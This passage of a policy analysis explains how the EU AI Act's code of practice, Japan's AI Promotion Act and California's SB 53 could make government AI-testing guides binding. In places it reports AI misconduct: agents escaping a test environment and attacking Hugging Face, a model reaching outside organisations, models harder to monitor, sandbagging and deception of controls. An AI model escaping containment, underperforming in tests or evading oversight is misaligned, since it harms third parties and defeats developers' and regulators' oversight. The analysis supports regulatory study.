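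The Act does not name any protocols. Article 56 leaves such detail to codes of practice and requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and support their drafting. Independent experts appointed by the Commission worked on the current code for nine months and revised it after comments from developers and civil society groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers the duties in Article 55. Other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

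A developer that follows the code can rely on it to show compliance with Article 55. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard creates, and the code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. As first enacted, Article 56 also let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, but it does not appear to have done so for this one. Breaking a commitment in the code is therefore not an offence in itself. To fine a signatory for poor testing, the Commission would have to show that it breached Article 55, and the broken commitment would be part of the evidence.

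### What signatories promise

In the code, signatories state what they "will" do, whereas NIST's guides mostly use "should" or "consider". The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, expands the Act's short clause on evaluation into several pages. During development, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose. Before putting a model on the market, they must carry out a full risk assessment, with evaluations that meet a higher standard.

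Those evaluations need internal validity (accurate results in the test setting), external validity (results that are a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility. The glossary suggests ways to show internal validity, such as using large samples, measuring statistical significance and repeating the evaluation under different conditions. These are only examples, so a developer could run a test once and try to show internal validity some other way, though it would struggle to defend a score reported without a margin of error.

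Signatories must also try hard to bring out a model's full abilities, a process evaluators call elicitation. They must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant criminals or other misusers could, and give it the tools real users are likely to give it. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Draft AI 800-1 recommends much the same.

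The code is unusually specific about resources. Evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and enough time. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

The developer then writes a Model Report and gives it to the AI Office by the time the model is released. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The public may see much less than the AI Office, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

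Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's. The developer can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

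An external evaluator must have expertise, good security and no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This definition does not exclude government bodies, so tests by CAISI or UK AISI could probably count as external evaluations. An access agreement with either institute might therefore help a developer meet its European duties, although the code does not require a government tester.

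After releasing their most capable models, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to them, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### The one mention of the institutes

The chapter's operative text mentions the institutes only in Measure 2.1, on identifying risks. When signatories list the risks a model might pose, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, a panel of independent scientists, or other initiatives "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes". This is the old name of the network that published the joint testing guide in July 2026. The duty covers an initiative's information only if the AI Office has endorsed the initiative for this purpose.

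The AI Office does not appear to have announced such an endorsement. Even if it did, signatories would only have to take the information into account, and only when deciding which risks to examine. For example, if the network warned that models could help with a new kind of attack, a signatory would have to consider adding that attack to its list. The joint guide explains how to run automated tests, so Measure 2.1 would not oblige anyone to follow it.

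On security, the code mentions a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, but it does not appear to cite any testing guide by NIST, UK AISI or J-AISI. AI 800-2 did not exist in July 2025, but the AI 800-1 draft and both Japanese guides did. In a separate statement that is not part of the code, the chairs praised UK AISI for its success in recruiting experts.

### How "state of the art" can bring in a guide

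The guides are more likely to matter under Measure 3.2, which requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Developers therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that their competitors use it too. Officials need evidence from outside the industry, and the institutes' guides are an obvious source.

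Suppose a signatory runs each test question once and reports a single total. The AI Office could reply that AI 800-2 recommends stating how uncertain a score is, and that the network, which includes the EU, has since built on AI 800-2 in its own guide. The signatory might answer that much of NIST's advice is only to "consider" a practice. That answer could defeat a claim under a purchase contract, but it would help less here because the signatory must run a state-of-the-art evaluation however AI 800-2 is worded.

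A guide agreed by ten governments probably describes established practice rather than the forefront, so the guides should not be treated as a full definition of the state of the art. Following every recommendation would not prove that a developer had done enough. The guides work better as a minimum, since a developer that leaves out a step the institutes recommend to ordinary evaluators can hardly claim to be ahead of best practice.

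Article 55 also requires "standardised" protocols and tools, but the newest methods are rarely standardised. The institutes' work could help with this too. Under the glossary, one way to show that a test is reproducible is to use publicly available tools, and UK AISI's free testing program, Inspect, is publicly available.

Signatories that rely on a particular method to follow the code must keep a record of why they chose it and show the record to the AI Office on request.

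A new guide could affect a model already on the market. Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. The code's examples include a development that materially improves evaluation methods. If CAISI's guide on uplift studies revealed a serious flaw in earlier studies, a signatory that had relied on one of them might have to repeat its assessment.

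The AI Office does not appear to have used an institute's guide in any of these ways yet, and no court has ruled on what "state of the art" means in Article 55.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
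| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either, but their absence does not prove that they refused.

The chapter on dangerous capabilities applies to fewer companies than the number of signatures suggests. It is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such developers. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no such model. xAI signed only this chapter and must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

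### The Commission's powers

Developers' duties under Article 55 began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Several rounds of requests since August |
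| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None |
| 93 | Require a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Impose fines | None |

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems but does not appear to have changed these powers. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to Gao (高, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

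The Commission can fine a developer for breaking its duties under the Act, giving misleading answers to a request, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring an order to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

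Article 92 lets the Commission compel an evaluation when the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Commission staff would have to choose a test method, and they could use the network's joint guide. If they did, the developer would face a test based on the guide even if it had never agreed to follow it.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

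The Commission has since focused on incidents during testing. In the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The institutes' guidance also covers external evaluation.

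In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Huang (黃, 2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, reports that both companies have replied and that the Commission has not found either in breach.

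Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that formal proceedings may follow in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has said only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

A case might fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not cover these activities. Huang also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who says that the Act can apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has European customers. The code's signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Commission could not fine them for breaking that promise during a period that the Act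 does not cover.

The AI Office also has few people to check what developers tell it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The chapter's chairs had recommended 100 for the Office's AI safety unit. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results itself.

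### How voluntary the code is

The Commission describes the code as voluntary, and no developer is legally required to sign it. Article 55 requires a result, which a developer can reach by other adequate means. xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, and Meta did not sign any of the code. A developer that invents a better test can use it without waiting for the code to be revised.

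A developer that does not sign the code still has to show that it complies, to officials who use the code as their point of comparison. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office would know less about how they comply. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, concludes from the first requests that the AI Office expects companies to sign or to comply with the three chapters "another way". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter "a minimum standard of practice". On this view, non-signatories can choose their methods, but their standards cannot be much lower than the code's.

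Some evidence suggests that staying out of the code attracts regulatory attention. TIC's en la Web reports that the copyright requests went especially to companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the AI Office, though skipping the talks is not the same as refusing to sign. A serious incident seems to draw more scrutiny than not signing does. On safety, the Commission has publicly pressed OpenAI and Anthropic hardest, although both signed the whole code.

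Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets the amount. A company that kept its commitments would probably pay less, but the Commission might treat signing and then ignoring them as a reason for a higher fine.

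## Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan has a statute on AI but, unlike the EU, cannot yet fine a developer for testing its models badly. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act came fully into force on 1 September that year, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. Under the Act, the government can study harmful uses of AI and advise the companies responsible, but it must rely on their cooperation. Some companies have refused to cooperate, and in November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would add penalties.

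### What the Act says

The Act is a "fundamental law", as the law firm White & Case explains in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. In Japan, this means a statute that sets basic policies and leaves detailed rules to later legislation. Most of the Act's 28 articles direct the government to take measures such as supporting research and training specialists. Three articles matter for testing. The wording below comes from the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), although only the Japanese text has legal force.

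Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or uses AI in a business, which includes both OpenAI and a bank with a chatbot. These businesses "must cooperate" with the government's AI measures, while universities and ordinary citizens only have to "endeavor" to cooperate. But the Act does not define cooperation or set a penalty for failing to cooperate. *AI Regulation in Japan*, from the legal publisher Chambers, calls the obligations on private companies "limited".

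Article 13 requires the government to establish guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms", but the Act does not list those norms. The obvious candidate is the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. The joint testing guide of July 2026 might also qualify, since Japan helped write it, but the institutes offered it as good practice for evaluators and did not call it a norm.

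Article 16 requires the government to collect information about AI and to analyse cases in which its improper development or use has infringed citizens' rights and interests. The government must then give companies guidance, advice and information based on the results, or take "other necessary measures". The article does not let officials demand documents, enter an office or order a company to change a model, although news reports often call it a power to investigate.

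Suppose a developer has never tested whether its chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, and a journalist finds that it does. The government could ask for the developer's test records and advise it to follow J-AISI's guide to red teaming, but the developer could decline to do either without committing an offence. If nobody had yet used the instructions to hurt anyone, officials might have trouble fitting the case into the main wording of Article 16, although the article also allows "other research and studies".

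### From the Act to J-AISI's guides

The Act does not mention J-AISI, which the government had set up 15 months before the Diet passed the Act. The closest connection is Article 25, which lets the AI Strategic Headquarters ask public agencies for materials, opinions and explanations. The headquarters is made up of the prime minister and all other ministers, and the agencies it can ask include J-AISI's parent, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). The headquarters can therefore call on J-AISI's expertise, but Article 25 gives J-AISI no authority over developers.

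Several policy documents lie between the Act and J-AISI's guides, and none of them makes the guides compulsory.

| Document | Adopted by | Link to the next document | Position of J-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act (May 2025) | The Diet | Requires a basic plan (Article 18) and guidelines (Article 13) | Not mentioned |
| AI Basic Plan (December 2025) | The Cabinet | Sets government policy, including on guidelines | Appears as a body to strengthen |
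| Article 13 guideline (December 2025) | AI Strategic Headquarters | Appears to leave practical detail to existing guidelines | No power over developers |
| AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 (March 2026) | Two ministries | Appears to cite J-AISI's guides as reference material | Source of technical advice |

The Basic Plan directs ministries but creates no duties for companies. The government began revising it after six months because AI was advancing quickly, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In the draft revision of June 2026, the government stressed the danger of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

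The Act itself calls for only two of the documents in the table, the plan and the Article 13 guideline. The guideline sets out general principles, such as safety, fairness and transparency, for organisations to apply voluntarily. These principles do not cover testing details such as how many times to run a benchmark.

The AI Guidelines for Business are closer to instructions for companies, with separate advice for AI developers, providers of AI services and businesses that use those services. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published the first version in April 2024, more than a year before the Act, so the Guidelines did not originally depend on it. J-AISI then based its guide to evaluation perspectives on the Guidelines' principles. The guide therefore draws its authority from the Guidelines, which refer readers to it only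 for further help.

The ministries may soon change the Guidelines' section on the risks of AI. An expert group has been reviewing it since August 2026, according to *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026), by the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞). IPA has published summaries of the group's three meetings but not the officials' papers. If the risks are reclassified, J-AISI might need to add topics to its own guide.

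A lawyer could try to get round the gaps in the chain by arguing that J-AISI's guides are part of the government's AI measures, with which businesses "must cooperate" under Article 7. This reading is possible, but it would have little effect without a penalty.

### Administrative guidance

The Act's reliance on advice makes more sense given Japan's long practice of *gyōsei shidō*, or administrative guidance, in which officials ask companies to do things that no law requires. A ministry might ask banks to lend less for property, or a manufacturer to delay a product. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 defines administrative guidance as guidance, recommendations or advice by which an administrative body asks particular persons to act, or not to act, without legally ordering them to.

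J-AISI's published guides probably do not meet this definition, because they are addressed to everyone. If the Cabinet Office wrote to a developer asking it to test a model as the guides recommend, the letter would be administrative guidance. The guides would then have a ministry's backing, but the developer could still legally refuse.

The 1993 statute protects companies that do refuse:

- Officials must not exceed their agency's responsibilities, and must remember that guidance depends on voluntary cooperation (Article 32).
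- They must not treat anyone unfavourably for declining (also Article 32).
- If they control a permit, they must not use that power to force a company to comply (Article 34).
- They must make clear what they want and who is responsible, and normally put it in writing if the company asks (Article 35).
- If they make the same request of several companies, they must normally publish what it has in common (Article 36).

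Japanese officials must put guidance in writing if a company asks, and the company can use the document to show a court or a newspaper what the government wanted. American developers may not be able to get such a document when an official telephones them.

Japanese courts have also enforced the limits on guidance. The city of Musashino asked housing developers to contribute money towards schools, and its published policy allowed it to refuse water to buildings whose developers did not comply. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that the city had gone beyond seeking a voluntary contribution and acted illegally. In another case, a prefecture recommended that a man abandon his plans to open a hospital. Ignoring the recommendation would almost certainly have kept the hospital out of the public health insurance system, so in 2005 the Supreme Court allowed him to challenge the recommendation in court.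 Like the American judges in *Appalachian Power*, the court considered the document's practical effect as well as its legal form.

Companies usually comply anyway. Most will later need something from the same ministry, perhaps a licence, a subsidy or a sympathetic hearing on a new regulation, and they would struggle to prove that an official had treated them less favourably as punishment. In 1965 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal Industries refused. The ministry threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo soon gave way. Article 32 would now forbid such a threat, but a company might still expect one.

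This pressure is probably weaker on foreign AI developers. A Japanese bank needs its regulator's permission to operate, but a developer in San Francisco needs no Japanese licence to release a model. The developer does have Japanese customers, and it may want government contracts or approval to build data centres. But a company with few plans in Japan has little reason to do what the Cabinet Office asks.

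### Naming companies in public

The government could also publish the name of a company that ignored its advice. The Act does not expressly provide for this, but commentators infer the power from Article 16, under which the government can provide information to companies and "other people" and take other necessary measures. Press coverage in 2025 often described publication as one of the bill's sanctions.

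Other Japanese statutes have explicit publicity clauses. The personal information law, for instance, lets the data protection regulator announce that a company has disobeyed its order. The Diet left such a clause out of the AI Promotion Act. The government can still warn people about a dangerous product, because agencies give such warnings without special authority. Naming a company to punish it for refusing advice is more doubtful, since Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act forbids unfavourable treatment for refusing. Many Japanese scholars of administrative law also think that publicity used as a punishment needs a clear basis in statute.

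A well-known developer might fear such an announcement more than a small fine, because a Japanese company choosing between two models could easily pick the one the government had not criticised. A developer that releases its model anonymously and for free has no reputation for the announcement to damage.

### How the government has used the Act

The best evidence of how Article 16 works in practice comes from a working group that the Cabinet Office set up in October 2026 to review the law. In an outline dated 18 November, the group stated that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. The outline does not identify the companies or the investigations, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), so it is unclear whether a major developer withheld important test results or a small firm failed to return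 a questionnaire.

The government has also publicly pressed individual companies. In October 2025, after users of OpenAI's Sora 2 video generator made clips resembling Japanese anime characters, it asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. The digital minister suggested that the government could use the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not resolve the problem voluntarily. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from making sexualised images of real people without their consent. X restricted the feature that month, but several other governments were also pressing it to do so, so the effect of Japan's request is hard to judge.

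Both requests concerned harm that was already visible, which fits Article 16's wording. The government does not appear to have told a company to follow a J-AISI guide in either request, or to have published any formal Article 16 advice on how to test a model.

### Penalties in other laws

A developer that ignores advice under the AI Promotion Act may still break another law. The Cabinet Office describes the Act as working "along with existing laws and business acts". Hogan Lovells (2025) notes that Japan has traditionally dealt with AI through general statutes and non-binding guidelines.

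Privacy law is probably the best way to give J-AISI's guides legal effect. It requires businesses to take "necessary and appropriate" measures to keep personal data secure. If a company's chatbot leaked customers' medical details, the regulator could compare the company's precautions with J-AISI's advice on testing for such leaks, then order improvements. A company that disobeys an order can be fined up to ¥100 million, and a responsible individual can be imprisoned for up to a year. The penalty would be for disobeying the order, but the regulator would have relied partly on J-AISI's guide to decide what the order required.

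Similarly, a company needs approval before it sells software that diagnoses disease, and the reviewers could ask for the kind of test results that J-AISI recommends. Selling an unapproved medical device is a crime. Criminal law also covers people who misuse AI, for example by creating malware with a chatbot's help.

These statutes mostly apply when someone uses AI for a particular purpose. At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, a member pointed out that sector laws do not regulate a model's development and experimental stages (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*, 2026). A general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power station might therefore be released without any Japanese regulator having had the right to see its test results.

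### Whether a law without penalties was enough

Supporters of the Act mainly wanted more people to use AI. Japan was behind other countries in developing and adopting it, and the government hoped to make the country the most AI-friendly in the world. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* says the drafters avoided strict rules and penalties that might discourage investment.

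Their approach also suits a subject that changes quickly. The ministries can issue a new version of the AI Guidelines for Business without a vote in the Diet, and J-AISI can revise a test method as soon as it finds a better one. A company that knows officials can't fine it may also be more willing to tell them about its mistakes.

The Act works best on companies already inclined to cooperate. A developer that wants to hide a bad test result can refuse to hand it over, and Article 16 gives the government no way to compel disclosure. Members of the working group said that the voluntary system worked in some areas but not in others, and one suggested that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Others noted that Article 16 focuses on harm that has already happened and asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely.

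The refusals the working group recorded are fairly strong evidence for this criticism, even without the companies' names. They do not prove that voluntary testing guidance has failed, because the outline covers requests for information, not whether companies follow J-AISI's guides.

### The bill to add penalties

The Act requires the government to review how it is working and to make changes if necessary. Hogan Lovells predicted in June 2025 that it could lead to significant regulation. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government has not yet submitted the bill to the Diet.

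Under the working group's outline of 18 November, providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures against serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. They would also have to report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. The government could recommend safety measures and then order a provider to take them.

The group preferred "indirect" penalties, which apply only when a company defies the government, and rejected direct punishment for how a company develops or uses AI. A developer that skipped a test could be fined only if it then refused to report to the government or disobeyed an order to fix the problem. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the proposed maximum fine at ¥100 million (about $628,000) and also mentions on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. The article is a secondary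 account, and the figures may change. A fine of that size would matter little to a large developer, which could be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover in the EU, but prison terms might worry its managers in Tokyo.

The outline proposes writing an expanded role for J-AISI into the Act, which currently gives it none, but does not describe that role. J-AISI might be most useful in helping decide which models the law covers. The EU and California decide this by the amount of computing power used in training. A member of the working group objected that developers will need less computing power over time, so the law should also consider what a model can do. That would require measuring models' capabilities, and J-AISI already evaluates models.

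The guides could also become binding through the government's new power to give orders. Officials could recommend that a developer repeat its tests as J-AISI's red-teaming guide describes. If the developer refused, they could order it to repeat them, and it could be fined for disobeying. The outline does not refer to the guides, so whether officials could do this depends on how the drafters define a safety measure and how much detail they allow in an order.

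Foreign companies would be covered if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, had told the working group that rules that did not cover foreign providers would put the burden on domestic ones. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a model's release. Anthropic supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, but wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries. If Japan agreed to that, a developer might satisfy Japanese law with tests it ran under another government's guidance, and J-AISI's guides would matter less.

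Enforcement abroad will be difficult whatever the bill says. Japanese officials cannot inspect an office in California without American consent, and a developer with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore a fine. The working group also discussed open-weight models whose developers nobody can identify. The government would have nobody to send an order to, even though people in Japan could still download such a model.

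## US laws that hold developers to their safety frameworks

Unlike Japan, California can already penalise a developer for breaking its own promises about testing. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets developers choose their tests, but requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that states how it tests for and manages severe risks. If a developer copies a recommendation from a NIST guide into its framework, following that recommendation becomes a legal duty, though a developer can avoid this by writing nothing specific.

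### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for another approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The new act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must:

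1. Publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models.
2. Comply with the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
3. Publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part outside evaluators played.
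4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
5. Report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. NIST's guides on misuse and uplift deal with risks that fit this definition well, whereas a benchmark of how accurately a model summarises contracts would not.

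Only the state Attorney General can sue for a penalty, although employees can bring their own cases under the act's whistleblower rules. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but the act does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer promised to repeat 500 tests but ran each only once, it might have committed one violation or 500.

### How a NIST guide becomes enforceable

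The first subject on the list is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act does not name any documents. NIST calls AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 guidelines rather than standards, so a developer could argue that it need not discuss them. Even if the act covers them, the developer only has to describe its approach, and a statement such as "we monitor NIST's publications and adopt what we find useful" would probably be enough.

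Suppose a developer instead writes that it will report item-level results for every biological-weapons benchmark, following AI 800-2, but then releases a model and reports only total scores. The Attorney General would have to prove that the framework contained the promise and that the company broke it, but not that the omission made the model dangerous, that anyone suffered harm or that the company meant to mislead. The difficulty of the case would depend largely on how the promise was worded.

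| Wording in the framework | What the Attorney General would have to show |
|---|---|
| "NIST guidance informs our testing" | That the company paid no attention to the guidance at all |
| "We follow NIST AI 800-2" | That the company disregarded a recommendation, many of which only ask it to "consider" something |
| "We report item-level results for every biological-weapons benchmark" | One benchmark report without them |

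Under SB 53, a precise promise therefore creates more legal risk than a vague one, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to delete the most useful commitments in its framework. The act also does not forbid a company from weakening its framework. A developer could drop the promise of item-level results, publish the new text with a short justification and release its next model under the weaker terms. It could also make the change and publish it up to 30 days later, although the Attorney General might argue that the old text applied until the new one was published.

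A company breaks the act if it makes a material change and never publishes it. Outsiders can sometimes catch this by comparing saved copies of the document. *Silent Revision* (2026) is about such undisclosed changes.

Some pressures, however, encourage detailed frameworks. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give the AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria, so many of the same companies have to write a detailed document anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues for public comparisons. If one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, its competitors can't easily claim that doing so is impractical. But a company can accept a poor score, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard that would force it to improve.

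### Federal guidance in place of California's reporting rule

SB 53 also allows federal guidance to become binding regardless of how a framework is worded. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rule. The document must set reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

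A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the office. As long as the developer meets the federal document's standards, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rule. Failing to meet them violates SB 53, even if the federal agency that wrote the document meant it only as advice. The developer can opt out by revoking its declaration. The office must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions, so NIST, for example, could not relax California's law by weakening a designated guide.

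The office does not appear to have designated any document yet. AI 800-2 would not qualify, because it does not deal with incident reports. AI 800-1 probably would not either, because its disclosure recommendations are much looser than a 15-day deadline. To produce one that qualifies, CAISI would have to write a guide specifically on reporting incidents. Even then, a federal guide could replace only the incident-reporting duty, not the duty to publish a framework and follow it.

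### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice after the law's first year. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies check the claims. The study treats several basic questions as open, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, both of which have a role in putting the law into practice.

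SB 53's weak point is checking whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks. No California agency has a general power to specify what a framework must contain. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General update the act's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final version leaves even those updates to the Legislature.

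The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). Its framework promised extra safeguards for models with high cyber capability, and OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. An ambiguous promise is better for the Attorney General than no promise, but a judge would have to accept the stricter reading before imposing a penalty.

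The same group made a simpler complaint in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models. If that is right, the case would depend much less on interpretation, because it is easy to check whether a document is on the website.

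The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents revealed a different gap in SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident did not meet the act's reporting threshold. Under the act, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 as a bill, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

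California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and served it a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

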